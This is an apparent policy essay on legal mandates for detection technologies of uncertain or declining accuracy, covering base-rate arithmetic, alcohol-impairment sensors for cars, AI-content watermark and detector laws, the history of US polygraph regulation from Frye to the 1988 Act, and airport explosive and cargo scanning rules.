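# Legal mandates for detection technologies of unknown or declining accuracy

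## How detectors fail and what a legal mandate changes

A detection mandate is a legal duty to install, use, supply or submit to a technology that sorts things or people into "target" and "not target". Governments have imposed such duties for lie detectors, cargo scanners, age checks on websites and, most recently, the marks that identify AI-generated content. All of these technologies make mistakes, but so do customs officers and doctors, and errors alone are not an objection to a mandate. Problems arise when legislators impose the duty before anyone has measured how often the technology errs, or when the people it should catch learn to evade it.

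In November 2021 the US Congress ordered a device of this sort for new passenger cars. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act gave the Department of Transportation three years to issue a standard for technology that monitors drivers "passively", with no action on their part, "accurately" identifies those who may be impaired or over the legal alcohol limit, and then prevents or limits the car's operation. The act sets no numerical threshold for "accurately". Five years later there is no standard. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives as the main reason that the agency had found no commercial product that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, by the columnist Lauren Fix (2026), reports that NHTSA had not formally proposed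 a rule as of 24 October 2026.

The agency's figures show how hard it would be to detect impairment "accurately." Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and an estimated 127 million episodes of driving involve alcohol impairment. NHTSA warned that even 99.9% accuracy could mean millions to tens of millions of errors annually. The total could be higher still. If each episode is one trip, and the sensor is wrong on one trip in a thousand whether the driver is impaired or sober, it will stop about 127 million impaired drivers and about 227 million sober ones each year. Only about 36% of its stops would be correct.

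### Four measures of error

The detection rate is the share of true targets that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that it flags. Medical writers call the detection rate sensitivity and usually report specificity, the share of healthy people whom a test clears, instead of the false positive rate. Neither rate shows how likely an alarm is to be right. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, makes this point about medicine, where doctors want to know the chance that a patient with a positive result is ill. That chance is the predictive value, and it depends on both the detector and the base rate, the share of everything tested that really is a target.

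Write s for the detection rate, f for the false positive rate and p for the base rate. Among N things tested, pN are targets, and the detector flags spN of them. The other (1 − p)N are not targets, and it flags f(1 − p)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives:

predictive value = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a website receives 1,000,000 files, 1% of them synthetic, and its detector catches 95% of the synthetic files and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. Uploaders then learn to disguise their synthetic files, and the detection rate falls to 50% while everything else stays the same.

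| | Before evasion | After evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic files flagged | 9,500 | 5,000 |
| Genuine files flagged | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Chance that a flagged file is synthetic | 49% | 34% |
| Synthetic files that pass unflagged | 500 | 5,000 |
| Chance that an unflagged file is synthetic | 0.05% | 0.5% |

Even when nobody is trying to evade it, a detector with respectable error rates is wrong about half the time it flags a file. Evasion makes its flags somewhat less reliable, but does most of its damage among the files that pass, which become ten times as likely to be fake without any alarm to signal the change.

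Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a psychological test should produce more correct decisions than a person could reach from the base rate alone. The detector in the example fails this standard because it makes 10,400 mistakes (500 misses and 9,900 false alarms), while a clerk who called every file genuine would make 10,000. Whether the detector is still worth using depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A bank may be willing to check two documents again to catch one forgery, but a driver whose car won't start because of a false alarm gets no second check.

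The base rate also explains why a tool that works well in expert hands can disappoint once a law extends it to everyone. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* calculates that if a test catches 90% of cases and clears 80% of healthy people, 82% of its positive results are correct when half of those tested are ill. When 5% are ill, only 19% of positive results are correct. Police who test drivers already swerving across the road are testing a group with a high rate of impairment, while a sensor in every car would test mostly unimpaired drivers. The US National Academies made a well-known calculation of this kind in 2003 for the polygraph screening of government employees.

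Often nobody knows the base rate. *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* treats this as a problem in its own right, because uncertainty about p makes the predictive value uncertain too. The detector in the example has a predictive value of 9% if one file in a thousand is synthetic and 91% if one in ten is. Even with excellent laboratory data on a detector, a legislator cannot tell how likely a flag is to be correct without knowing how common the detector's targets are.

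Even when a system requires many suspicious signs before it raises an alarm, most of its alerts can be false. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) analyzes a system that checks 1,000 attributes of each person, each with a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent one, and flags anyone with at least 15 matches. An innocent person matches five on average and has a 0.0226% chance of reaching 15, yet a city of one million innocent people still produces about 226 false alerts. If ten real offenders lived there and the system caught them all, about 4% of its alerts would be correct.

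Flags are more reliable when the false positive rate is well below the base rate. For the car sensor, a rate of about one in 1,800 would make half the flags correct, and about one in 16,000 would make nine in ten correct. Few detectors come near these rates. Stefan Axelsson drew attention to the base-rate problem in computer security in 2000, but *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most machine-learning systems in the field still had false positive rates of around one in a hundred.

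### Unknown accuracy and declining accuracy

A detector's accuracy is unknown when nobody has measured its error rates under the conditions in which the law requires its use. It can remain unknown even after laboratory tests, because the volunteers, lighting, files or motives may differ from those outside. Sometimes only one of the two error rates is unknown. Designers of a text watermark, a hidden signal in the wording, can use its statistics to set the false positive rate in advance, but those statistics do not show how many marked texts will still be detectable after a rewrite. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) found that scores for all three watermarks in its paraphrasing test dropped even when the reworded text kept its meaning. It borrows the phrase "symbolic compliance" for cases where a mandate and its implementations both exist but no one has validated the connection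 between them.

A detector's accuracy can decline even if it was tested well before adoption. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to regard sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable", which is reasonable for a blood test because few patients try to fool it. It is a poor assumption for a device that can keep people from getting something they want, because they have a reason to fool it.

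The most obvious cause of decline is evasion, as smugglers repack their goods and forgers learn which edits destroy a mark. But a detector can also get worse without any evasion, because the things it examines change. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images on material from successive half-years. One specialised detector, RINE, caught 74.7% of AI images from early 2023 and 39.3% of those from late 2025; another, BFree, fell from 70.7% to 41.7%. The material a detector should leave unflagged changes too. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) found in experiments that shifts over time in the way people write led detectors of AI text to flag human writing. The remaining cause is poor upkeep, as when sensors drift out of calibration or contracts for software updates lapse. This is more likely when a mandate funds installation but not maintenance.

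Decline is easy to miss because people complain when a detector wrongly flags them but not when it fails to catch them. In the image study, the false positive rate stayed roughly level while the detection rate collapsed. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes how the gap in reliability can grow unnoticed when a detector has a fixed threshold and no labelled examples from newer image generators.

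An average can hide the problem even when somebody measures accuracy. The 95% detection rate in the example could mean that the detector caught most files of every sort. It could also mean that 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic files came from people who made no effort to hide them, and the detector caught all of those but none of the 500 from fraudsters who had stripped out every trace. In the second case, the detection rate relevant to a law against fraud is zero. Adoption tends to push reality towards that case, since the people with most to lose from detection have the strongest reason to learn how to avoid it. A test on a random sample of targets will therefore overstate the detector's performance against fraudsters, and only a test that includes determined evaders can show by how much.

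### What compulsion adds

All of this applies to detectors bought by choice, but a buyer can switch a detector off, replace it next month, or keep quiet about which model is in use. A legal duty removes much of that freedom and gives adversaries a fixed target, with published requirements and a long life. A duty to give the public a detector makes evasion easier still, because a forger can alter a file and resubmit it until it passes. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generative AI to offer a free checking tool, and the state amended it on 30 September 2026 to allow reasonable limits on access that prevent malicious use (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). Drafters have at least avoided the crudest mistake, which is to prescribe a particular technology. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43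 US and EU bills and laws on marking AI content and found none that did so, except as an example.

A mandate also changes who is harmed by errors. Someone who buys a car alarm that gives false alarms can remove it, but a sober driver stranded at night by a mandatory sensor never chose to have one. NHTSA is also concerned about what happens if a car stops in a traffic lane. Statutes seldom specify who compensates drivers harmed by such errors or how they can appeal.

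A subtler problem is false reassurance. When a law requires labels on AI images, unlabelled images start to seem verified. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge news posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Labels helped slightly with false claims beside AI images, which participants recognised 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without. But people who saw labels became worse at spotting false claims beside human-made images and more inclined to reject true claims beside AI ones. These effects were small, but legislators should worry that better labelling did not remove them. For human-made images, the group that saw only correct labels did no better than the group that saw some wrong ones. Earlier work on misinformation warnings found a similar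 "implied truth effect", which persists after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

Finally, a mandate creates an industry with a stake in keeping it. Voluntary customers leave when a product stops working, but a firm keeps customers who are legally required to buy for as long as the mandate lasts, so it has little reason to welcome independent tests that might end the requirement.

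### The case for mandating early

There is still a serious argument for legislating before the technology is ready, because some detectors will never become ready on their own. Fábrega and colleagues point out that companies have commercial reasons not to mark their AI output. OpenAI reportedly held back from watermarking ChatGPT's text in 2024 partly because it might lose users. A duty that binds every competitor removes that disadvantage and creates a market for tools. It can also fund independent testing and force companies to agree on common standards, without which one company's detector can't read another's marks.

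A mandate can also produce data. NHTSA wants to study how conditions inside a vehicle affect alcohol sensors, but it cannot do so properly because no production vehicle has touch or breath sensors of this kind. A regulator that waits for proof may be waiting for evidence that only deployment can produce, and the harm continues in the meantime. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes involving at least one driver over the alcohol limit.

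Experience with automatic emergency braking, which detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes, is a reason not to expect too much improvement from a mandate. NHTSA issued a demanding rule in 2024 with a deadline of September 2029. In November 2026 it proposed moving the deadline to 2031 because, according to its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, "the technology has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Safety campaigners called the delay unnecessary, and they may be right that a firm date would have pushed manufacturers to work harder. Still, braking is the favourable case, since pedestrians do not try to hide from the sensor and more engineering should reduce errors. Where the targets adapt, money and time improve evasion methods as well as the detector, so the argument that a mandate will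 bring the investment needed to make the detector accurate is much weaker.

### Legal forms

The harm an inaccurate detector does depends a good deal on the kind of law behind it. A duty to install, like the one for cars, makes the manufacturer responsible for compliance and gives the device to people who may never have wanted it. A duty to supply a detection tool, like California's, leaves everyone else free to ignore it. A duty to take a test, which employers and security agencies have imposed with the polygraph, is the harshest on individuals, who may lose a job or a clearance over a false positive.

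Laws on AI content add a duty to mark that content, which gives detectors something to find. The duty usually falls on the people who use AI tools. Fábrega and colleagues counted 26 documents that place it on them and 14 that place it on the companies that provide the models. Seven documents forbid removing marks, which makes evasion an offence but could also catch people whose software strips a mark when it compresses an image. Many of these laws include a state-of-the-art clause, which requires performance only as far as current technology allows. The clause protects companies from impossible obligations, but it also means that the required accuracy can be low and can't be determined from the statute.

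Two other forms of law instead restrict the use of detectors. Rules of evidence determine whether a court may hear a detector's result, so someone has to argue about its error rates before the result can hurt a defendant. A ban forbids using a detector for some purpose, however accurate its owner believes it is. American law applied both to the polygraph, starting with rules of evidence.

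## The polygraph, from courtroom exclusion to workplace ban, 1921–1988

### *Frye* and general acceptance

In the early 1920s William Moulton Marston, a psychologist with a law degree, believed that blood pressure could show whether a witness was lying. He distrusted ordinary testimony. The historian Jill Lepore recounts in *On Evidence* that Marston staged an incident before a class of practising attorneys, none of whom noticed the knife in it. Days later two of his students became involved in the murder trial of James Alphonso Frye. Frye had confessed to killing a prominent Washington doctor and then retracted the confession, as *Frye's Backstory* (2014) describes in detail. Marston repeatedly measured Frye's systolic pressure, the peak pressure at each heartbeat, and concluded that the retraction was truthful.

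The trial judge refused to hear Marston's testimony or allow a new test in court, and the jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder. On appeal, his lawyers argued that telling the truth takes no effort, while lying takes a conscious effort that raises blood pressure. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the D.C. Circuit upheld the trial judge in a 669-word opinion that did not consider how often the test was wrong. The judges held that a technique must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs" before an expert can testify from it, and that physiologists and psychologists had not yet accepted this one.

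The general acceptance rule dominated American law on expert evidence for seventy years, until the Supreme Court's Daubert test replaced it in federal courts in 1993, and several states still follow it. Its advantage is that judges don't have to estimate error rates, which they are badly placed to do, but someone must still decide whose acceptance counts. *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), a review by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, noted that a judge could turn to physiologists, psychologists or the polygraph examiners themselves. Courts also admitted expert opinion with a worse record than the polygraph's. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld a death sentence that relied on psychiatrists' predictions of future violence, while acknowledging that such predictions were right no more than a third of the time.

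### How an examiner reaches a verdict

Marston relied on blood pressure alone. By the mid-1920s others had assembled the basic parts of the modern polygraph. The technology had hardly changed when the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), a report on the bill that led to the workplace ban, described it. Tubes around the chest and abdomen track breathing, a cuff on the upper arm tracks blood pressure, and electrodes on two fingers track sweating through changes in the skin's conductivity. Pens draw the three traces on a moving chart. Few people dispute that the instrument records these changes correctly, but no bodily reaction is unique to lying. Anger, shame or surprise can produce the same trace as deceit.

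Examiners compare a person's reactions to different questions. In criminal cases they mostly use the comparison question test, which older documents call the control question technique. It starts with an interview of 20 to 90 minutes, in which the examiner tries to persuade the subject that the machine will detect any lie. Examiners often use a card trick to do this. The subject picks a card, and the examiner goes through the possible numbers and identifies the card from the chart. Some private examiners have marked the deck to make sure they identify the right card.

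The examiner also uses the interview to prepare the questions. Suppose money is missing from an office. The relevant question is "Did you take $750 from Jones' office?" The comparison question concerns a vaguer misdeed of the same kind, such as "Before age 18, did you ever take anything of value?" Most people have, but the examiner wants a "no". If the subject admits to something, the examiner dismisses it as trivial and rewords the question to exclude it, until the subject answers "no" without being quite sure that is true. The examiner says that these questions show whether the subject is the type of person who would steal, and does not reveal that they serve only for comparison.

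Once the sensors are attached, the examiner asks relevant, comparison and neutral questions at intervals of 15 to 20 seconds, usually repeating the set to produce three or four charts. In numerical scoring, the examiner pairs each relevant question with a comparison question and compares the reactions on each trace. A stronger reaction to the comparison question scores a plus, and a stronger reaction to the relevant question scores a minus. A total above one threshold means "truthful", a total below another means "deceptive", and anything in between is inconclusive. If the result is "deceptive", the examiner usually then seeks a confession.

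This method assumes that innocent people fear the comparison question more, because they doubt their own denial, while guilty people fear the relevant one more. But an honest clerk who expects to lose a job over the $750 may react most strongly to the question about it, and a thief who has learned how the scoring works can tense a muscle during the comparison questions and pass. The method depends on subjects not knowing which questions count, so its accuracy is liable to decline as descriptions of it spread.

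### Lie detectors in hiring

*Frye* bound judges but not employers. Banks, shops and other businesses with high staff turnover used the polygraph to screen applicants, check existing staff and investigate thefts. For screening they generally used an older and cruder procedure, the relevant/irrelevant test, which compares questions such as "Have you ever been fired from a job?" with neutral ones such as "Is today Tuesday?" Anyone can see which question matters, so a truthful applicant may well react to it too. Screening questions also cover an applicant's whole working life rather than a particular event. Many of these sessions lasted no more than 15 minutes. F. Lee Bailey, a trial lawyer who supported the polygraph, told senators that "polygraph tests" was a misnomer for these sessions.

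Nobody kept a count of the tests. The 1983 review cited estimates of over a million a year, 300,000 of them for employment. By 1988 the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources was using a figure of more than two million, of which about 70% were tests of job applicants, 15% random checks on staff and 15% inquiries into specific incidents. *Polygraph Testing* (1987), a Congressional Research Service brief by Gail McCallion, took a similar figure from a newspaper article. One witness calculated that at least 400,000 honest workers a year were wrongly labelled deceptive. The committee itself estimated that a ban would save between 100,000 and 300,000 people from losing a job opportunity through test errors, and conceded that the estimates it had received varied widely.

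State laws did little to slow the growth. Twelve states and the District of Columbia barred most private employers from requiring or requesting a test, and ten more allowed requests but not requirements. Employers found ways around both kinds of law. Some told workers they were suspected of theft but that the matter would be dropped if they could find a way to prove their innocence. In Maryland, where employers could not insist on a test, an applicant for a sales job declined one and then heard that the job would be at a Virginia store, where the test was compulsory. An examiner from Virginia came to Maryland to give it.

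### The 1983 review

The federal government was also planning to test more people. Federal agencies other than the CIA reported 22,597 examinations in 1982, up from 6,946 in 1973, and the National Security Agency (NSA) accounted for 9,672 of the 1982 total. In late 1982 the Defense Department drafted rules to extend screening to more people with access to highly classified information. In March 1983 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 84, which authorised agencies to require employees to take polygraph tests during leak investigations and to penalise those who refused. In October the Justice Department announced a policy that would let agency heads throughout the government test randomly selected employees with access to the most sensitive material. Members of the House had asked the Office of Technology Assessment in February to assess the scientific evidence for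 polygraph testing, and Congress froze the Defense Department's changes until April 1984.

The office found six earlier reviews, whose average accuracy figures ranged from 64% to 98%, partly because they calculated accuracy differently. The most favourable recent review, by the NSA's chief polygraph examiner, halved the apparent error by assuming that the polygraph was right half the time when it disagreed with the outcome used to check it. The office then selected 24 studies that met minimum scientific standards. Ten were field studies of real criminal cases, and the other 14 used simulated crimes, mostly with college students as suspects. Across the 24 studies, the detection rate ranged from about 35% to 100%.

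In the field studies, examiners correctly identified between 70.6% and 98.6% of the guilty, and their false positive rate ranged from zero to 75%. The 75% came from only eight suspects, whom the researchers counted as innocent because of how their court cases had ended, although an acquittal does not prove innocence. The review's averages for the ten studies give a detection rate of about 86% and a false positive rate of about 19%.

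Those averages are uncertain because it is hard to establish who was guilty. Most of the field studies relied on confessions, but a guilty person who beats the test has little reason to confess, so examiners' misses tend to drop out of the sample. In one set of 92 cases, confessions could settle only 16. Two other studies, which had panels of lawyers judge the case files without seeing the polygraph results, had nearly opposite findings. In one, examiners cleared 80% of innocent suspects but caught only 70.6% of guilty ones. In the other, they caught 91.5% of the guilty but cleared only 29.4% of the innocent. The office could not explain the difference.

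It concluded that the polygraph did better than chance in criminal investigations, but with error rates that could be considered significant. It found no scientific basis for using the polygraph in screening. Only four studies bore directly on screening, all had serious flaws, and none tested the uses that the administration was proposing. Evidence from criminal cases could not show that screening worked, because detectives generally turn to the polygraph after other work has produced a prime suspect, and they can ask about one known act. A screening examiner has neither advantage.

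The base rate makes the difference even larger. The office imagined a workforce with one wrongdoer in every 1,000 people and a polygraph that was 99% accurate. The test would catch the wrongdoer and also flag ten innocent people. With the average error rates from the field studies, it would flag about 190 innocent people for each wrongdoer. More than half of the suspects in those studies were guilty, so about 86% of the flags would be correct at the same error rates.

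### The Employee Polygraph Protection Act

Members of Congress introduced almost 50 bills on private-sector lie detectors between the early 1970s and 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *House Votes Worker Polygraph Test Ban* reports that on 4 November 1987 the House rejected, by 242 to 169, a substitute that would have let private testing continue under federal rules. The House then voted 254 to 158 for a ban, according to the same article. The Senate passed its own version in March 1988. President Reagan signed the compromise, the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, on 27 June, and it took effect on 27 December.

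The Act makes it unlawful for most private employers to require, request or suggest a lie detector test, use the results of one, or punish anyone for refusing. The ban covers voice stress analysers and any similar device that purports to diagnose honesty, though five groups may still use such tests. Violations carry a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and workers can sue.

| Who may test | Whom they may test | Limits on using the result |
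|---|---|---|
| Federal, state and local governments | Their own staff and applicants | None in the Act |
| Federal government, for intelligence or counterintelligence | Staff of certain contractors | None in the Act |
| Security firms (guards, armoured cars, alarms) | Applicants who would protect vital facilities, money or valuables | The result or a refusal cannot be the sole basis for a decision |
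| Companies that make, distribute or dispense controlled drugs | Applicants with direct access to the drugs; staff with access, during an investigation | The result or a refusal cannot be the sole basis for a decision |
| Any private employer investigating a specific loss | Staff who had access to the property and whom the employer reasonably suspects | The employer needs additional supporting evidence |

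In the last three cases the examiner must give the subject every relevant question in writing beforehand and let the subject stop at any time. A test must last at least 90 minutes, and an examiner may complete no more than five in a day. The examiner may not ask about religion, race, politics, sex or unions. These rules ended the 15-minute interview, but none of them concerns the examiner's error rates. The Act also requires additional evidence to dismiss someone who fails, but the facts that justified the employer's suspicion can serve as that evidence, so an employer with enough grounds to request a test may already have all the additional evidence it needs.

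### The employers' case

Employers argued that theft by staff cost them dearly and that the polygraph was a cheap way to limit it. Estimates of the losses reached $10 billion a year, and Representative Darden of Georgia, in the debate printed as the Congressional Record's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act* (1987), blamed internal theft for raising shop prices by 10 to 15%. The Senate committee replied that no one had shown it that losses were higher in the states that banned the test. This was a fair answer to employers who claimed a benefit, but it did not show that there was none, because no one had formally studied the costs and benefits.

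Employers also said that the threat of a test deterred thieves and that testing gave honest workers a way to clear their names. The committee found both points plausible and thought the exemption for specific losses preserved both benefits. Examiners cited confessions as proof that the machine worked, but the confessions show that people talk when they are frightened. One examiner quoted in the committee's report called the polygraph "the best confession-getter since the cattle-prod." An employer can learn something from such a confession about the person who made it, but nothing about the larger number who failed the test and had nothing to confess.

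Other opponents did not dispute the science but objected to federal regulation. The Department of Justice argued that regulating the polygraph was a matter for the states, and Senators Dan Quayle and Strom Thurmond agreed in dissent, though Quayle professed no belief in the test's validity. Cross-border evasion of the kind seen in Maryland was a good argument against leaving the matter to the states. Quayle had a stronger point when he mocked the committee for leaving written honesty tests alone because it had received few complaints about them. Complaints are a poor guide to accuracy, and the ban gave employers a reason to switch to tests whose error rates Congress had not examined.

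### Why the government kept the test

The committee's own bill had largely followed the evidence. It allowed private employers to use the polygraph only when investigating specific losses, where there was some sign that it worked. The final Act departed from the evidence by also letting security firms and drug companies screen applicants, but both versions departed from it most widely by exempting the government. McCallion had listed the coverage of public employers among the open issues in 1987, and members had raised it two years earlier in the hearings published as the House Subcommittee on Employment Opportunities' *Polygraphs in the Workplace* (1985).

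The committee defended the exemption for public employers by arguing that public employees could invoke the Constitution against their employer, as Texas state workers had just done successfully, while private employees could not. It also noted that the evidence of abuse came overwhelmingly from the private sector. For contractors, the committee cited a compelling interest in national security and the strictness of the Defense Department's rules, under which the polygraph only supplemented a wider investigation and nobody could be fired for failing it. These rules did protect existing staff, but the NSA could turn away applicants who refused its test.

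A failed polygraph test is probably less reliable evidence of guilt in an intelligence agency than in a shop, because spies are rarer than thieves and a foreign service can train its agents to pass. Quayle summed up the bill as a ban on an unreliable screening device "except where screening is important", and Thurmond called it a double standard. Missing a spy does far more harm than missing a thief, which could justify accepting many false alarms, but only if the test catches spies at a useful rate, which no study had shown. A passed test can also do harm if it leads colleagues to relax.

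Politics probably explains the exemption better than the stated reasons do. In 1976 a House committee recommended a complete ban on federal polygraph use, over the dissent of 13 of its members, but Congress never enacted one. The administration wanted more federal testing, and the intelligence agencies valued the admissions the test produced. Few members of Congress would have wanted to be blamed for a spy whom the polygraph might have caught. The exemption, which still stands in the U.S. Code's *Exemptions* (2024), left federal agencies free to require screening for far more of their staff in later decades.

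## Bomb detectors, cargo scanning and copy protection, 1989–2012

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act barred most private employers from using an unreliable detector. Congress could hardly ban bomb detectors, since airlines had no good substitute. Over the next two decades, it required proof that baggage scanners worked before anyone had to use them, set a deadline for cargo scanning but allowed postponements, and specified by statute which copy protection technology video recorders had to use.

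### The neutron machine

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people, 11 of them on the ground. The bombers had hidden a small amount of Semtex, a plastic explosive, in a radio-cassette player in a checked suitcase. Airport X-ray machines could not reliably detect Semtex. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which set security rules for US airlines, had been paying Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) since 1985 to develop a machine that might do so. The machine used thermal neutron analysis, in which a radioactive source directs neutrons into each bag, which makes the contents give off gamma rays, and a computer compares those rays with the pattern typical of explosives. Each machine weighed ten tons and cost about $1.1 million.

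In July 1989 the FAA proposed to make airlines install these bomb detectors, and a rule that took effect on 5 October gave it the power to do so. It planned to require 150 of them at about 40 airports within two years, at an estimated cost of $175 million. It had not approved any rival product. The FAA's Administrator argued that airlines had no other effective check for plastic explosives in baggage, and the agency expected a guaranteed market to encourage smaller and cheaper machines. The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) also argued that such technology can deter some terrorists by impressing them with the obstacles.

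The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990), which President Bush had set up after Lockerbie, found that the amount of explosive the FAA required a machine to detect was its staff's best guess. Nobody had tested how much explosive it takes to destroy an airliner. The Lockerbie bomb had probably contained between 30% and 60% of the required amount. On 21 April 1990 the commission's staff tested the machine at New York's JFK airport with suitcases containing real Semtex. Earlier tests there had used simulated explosives strapped to the outside of bags. The machine missed the required amount on two of ten passes, 60% of that amount on seven of eight, and 30% every time.

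These are small numbers, but SAIC's own staff put the detection rate for the specified amount at 80%. In normal operation, the rate was lower because operators limited false alarms by running bags through a second time. A bomb had to set off the alarm twice, which reduced the detection rate to 64% (80% of 80%). SAIC could make the machine sensitive enough to detect smaller bombs, but it would then flag far more harmless bags. At the machine's top speed of 600 bags an hour, each percentage point added to the false positive rate means opening six more suitcases an hour in front of their owners.

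The commission also rejected the FAA's economic argument. It expected that making airlines spend $175 million on one company's product would discourage work on better ones, and that the machines would give passengers a false sense of security. It advised the FAA to defer the requirement.

### Certification before obligation

Section 108 of the *Aviation Security Improvement Act of 1990*, which became law on 16 November, barred the FAA from requiring airlines to buy or deploy explosive-detection equipment until its Administrator had certified that equipment. Certification required tests, developed in consultation with scientists from outside the agency, showing that the equipment "can detect under realistic air carrier operating conditions" the types and amounts of explosive likely to destroy an airliner. Airlines could still choose to buy uncertified equipment, and the FAA could deploy it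 itself. For the first 18 months, the FAA could also order interim deployment of uncertified equipment if it decided that this would significantly enhance security, provided it notified Congress.

The FAA did not use this exception for the neutron machines. By November 1991 it had abandoned its plan and taken four of its six machines out of regular use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Science Corp.'s 'Magic Bullet' for Bomb Detection Misfires With FAA* (1991). The machines had met their specification, but the FAA conceded that the specification was wrong. Admiral Clyde Robbins, who was in charge of security, said that "we still don't have a piece of equipment that can do the job".

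In September 1993 the FAA published certification standards that set a required detection rate, a maximum false positive rate and a minimum number of bags per hour, though it keeps the figures secret. The other two requirements mattered because the statute had mentioned only detection, which a machine could achieve by flagging every bag. The National Research Council's *Configuration Management and Performance Verification of Explosives-Detection Systems* (1998) describes the procedure. A manufacturer submits one unit to the FAA's technical centre in Atlantic City, where staff run a standard set of similar-looking bags through it, some of them containing explosives. The machine must identify those bags without an operator's help. If it passes, every later copy of the model counts as certified.

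The Act also set a goal of having new equipment in place by November 1993. *Aviation Security* (1994), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the FAA had 40 detection projects but had run laboratory tests on only seven, none of which fully met its requirements. GAO also criticised the FAA for planning to certify equipment on laboratory tests alone, which could not show that it would work reliably from day to day. FAA officials objected that airport tests would add time and cost, and agreed to hold them only "as necessary" after approving a device. This seems inconsistent with the statute, which asks for realistic operating conditions.

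The first system passed in December 1994, 13 months after the target date. The Deseret News (1994) described it, InVision's CTX-5000, as working much like a hospital CT scanner, which combines X-ray images taken from many angles. Airlines had gone six years after Lockerbie without a certified detector, but they had not spent $175 million on machines that would probably have missed the Lockerbie bomb. The success of a different technology also supports the commission's fear that an early mandate would have tied airlines to the wrong one. The ban was not the only reason for this outcome, since annual federal funding for security research had more than tripled, from $9.9 million in 1989 to $35.9 million in 1994.

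The airport trials that GAO had wanted for the CTX-5000 soon showed that the scanner alone raised too many false alarms, and that the scanner and its operators together detected too few explosives. The National Academies' *Baseline Characteristics of Explosives-Detection Systems Based on X-ray-Computed Tomography* gives results from a trial at San Francisco with 131 test bags. The scanner alone achieved 102% of the detection rate required for certification, but its false positive rate on passengers' bags was 150% of the permitted maximum according to the study's table, and higher according to its text. Operators had to examine the image of each flagged bag, which took an average of 50 seconds in the first test. They cleared nearly all the false alarms but also some real ones, and the detection rate fell to 89% of the requirement.

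After TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in July 1996, Congress directed the FAA to temporarily deploy both certified and uncertified equipment. Investigators later concluded that fuel vapour had caused the explosion. The 1990 Act did not prevent the deployment, because the FAA was buying the machines itself rather than ordering airlines to buy them.

### The deadline after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) until 31 December 2002 to provide enough explosive detection systems to screen all checked baggage at US airports. Congress kept the certification rule, which is still in the U.S. Code, but certified scanners alone were not going to meet the deadline, so TSA had to certify other equipment too. TSA's *Explosives Trace Detection Systems; certification criteria* states that the agency would also use trace detectors,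 which analyse particles or vapour collected from a bag, and announces the criteria for certifying them.

TSA largely met its obligation, but with drawbacks. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005) found that it had placed trace detectors and minivan-sized scanners mainly in airport lobbies, as stand-alone machines. The large fleet was also slow to update. TSA tightened its detection requirements in 2005 and again in 2010, but GAO found that some scanners were still configured to meet the 1998 requirements in January 2011.

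Other equipment deteriorated. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes how the Department of Homeland Security took trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners from airports in 2015 and 2016 and tested them in a laboratory. Some no longer met their requirements, and one trace detector had a detection rate far below the required level. TSA officials told GAO that the cause was poor maintenance. Daily calibration had missed the problem because it checks only that a machine is working at a basic level. Airports cannot safely test with live explosives, so TSA now plans reviews every two to three years that use indirect measures such as image quality. In February 2026, TSA said it had tests for body scanners and CT systems, but GAO had not yet assessed the results.

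Covert tests, in which government agents try to smuggle mock weapons or explosives past security, come closest to measuring performance against determined evaders. Fortune (2015) reported that screeners had missed 67 of 70 items at passenger checkpoints. In one case a metal detector went off, but the officer who searched the agent failed to find a fake explosive taped to the agent's back. The 95% failure rate therefore applies to checkpoints and their staff, not to certified baggage scanners. Good Morning America reported that results from another round in 2017 were better but still poor. For checked baggage, the DHS inspector general's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) found weaknesses in the equipment, the procedures and the screeners' work, but the figures are secret. Secrecy keeps bombers from learning what the machines miss, but it also leaves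 passengers unable to tell whether certified scanners perform as certified.

### Scanning every sea container

Congress began cautiously with sea cargo, ordering a trial in October 2006 at three foreign ports with different volumes of trade. Every container bound for the United States was to be scanned there, which meant taking an X-ray or gamma-ray image of the closed container and checking the container for radiation. The images were to be sent to American officials. Under the U.S. Code, the Department of Homeland Security had a year to get this running, and was to press foreign governments to extend the system only if the Secretary found that the technology met set criteria.

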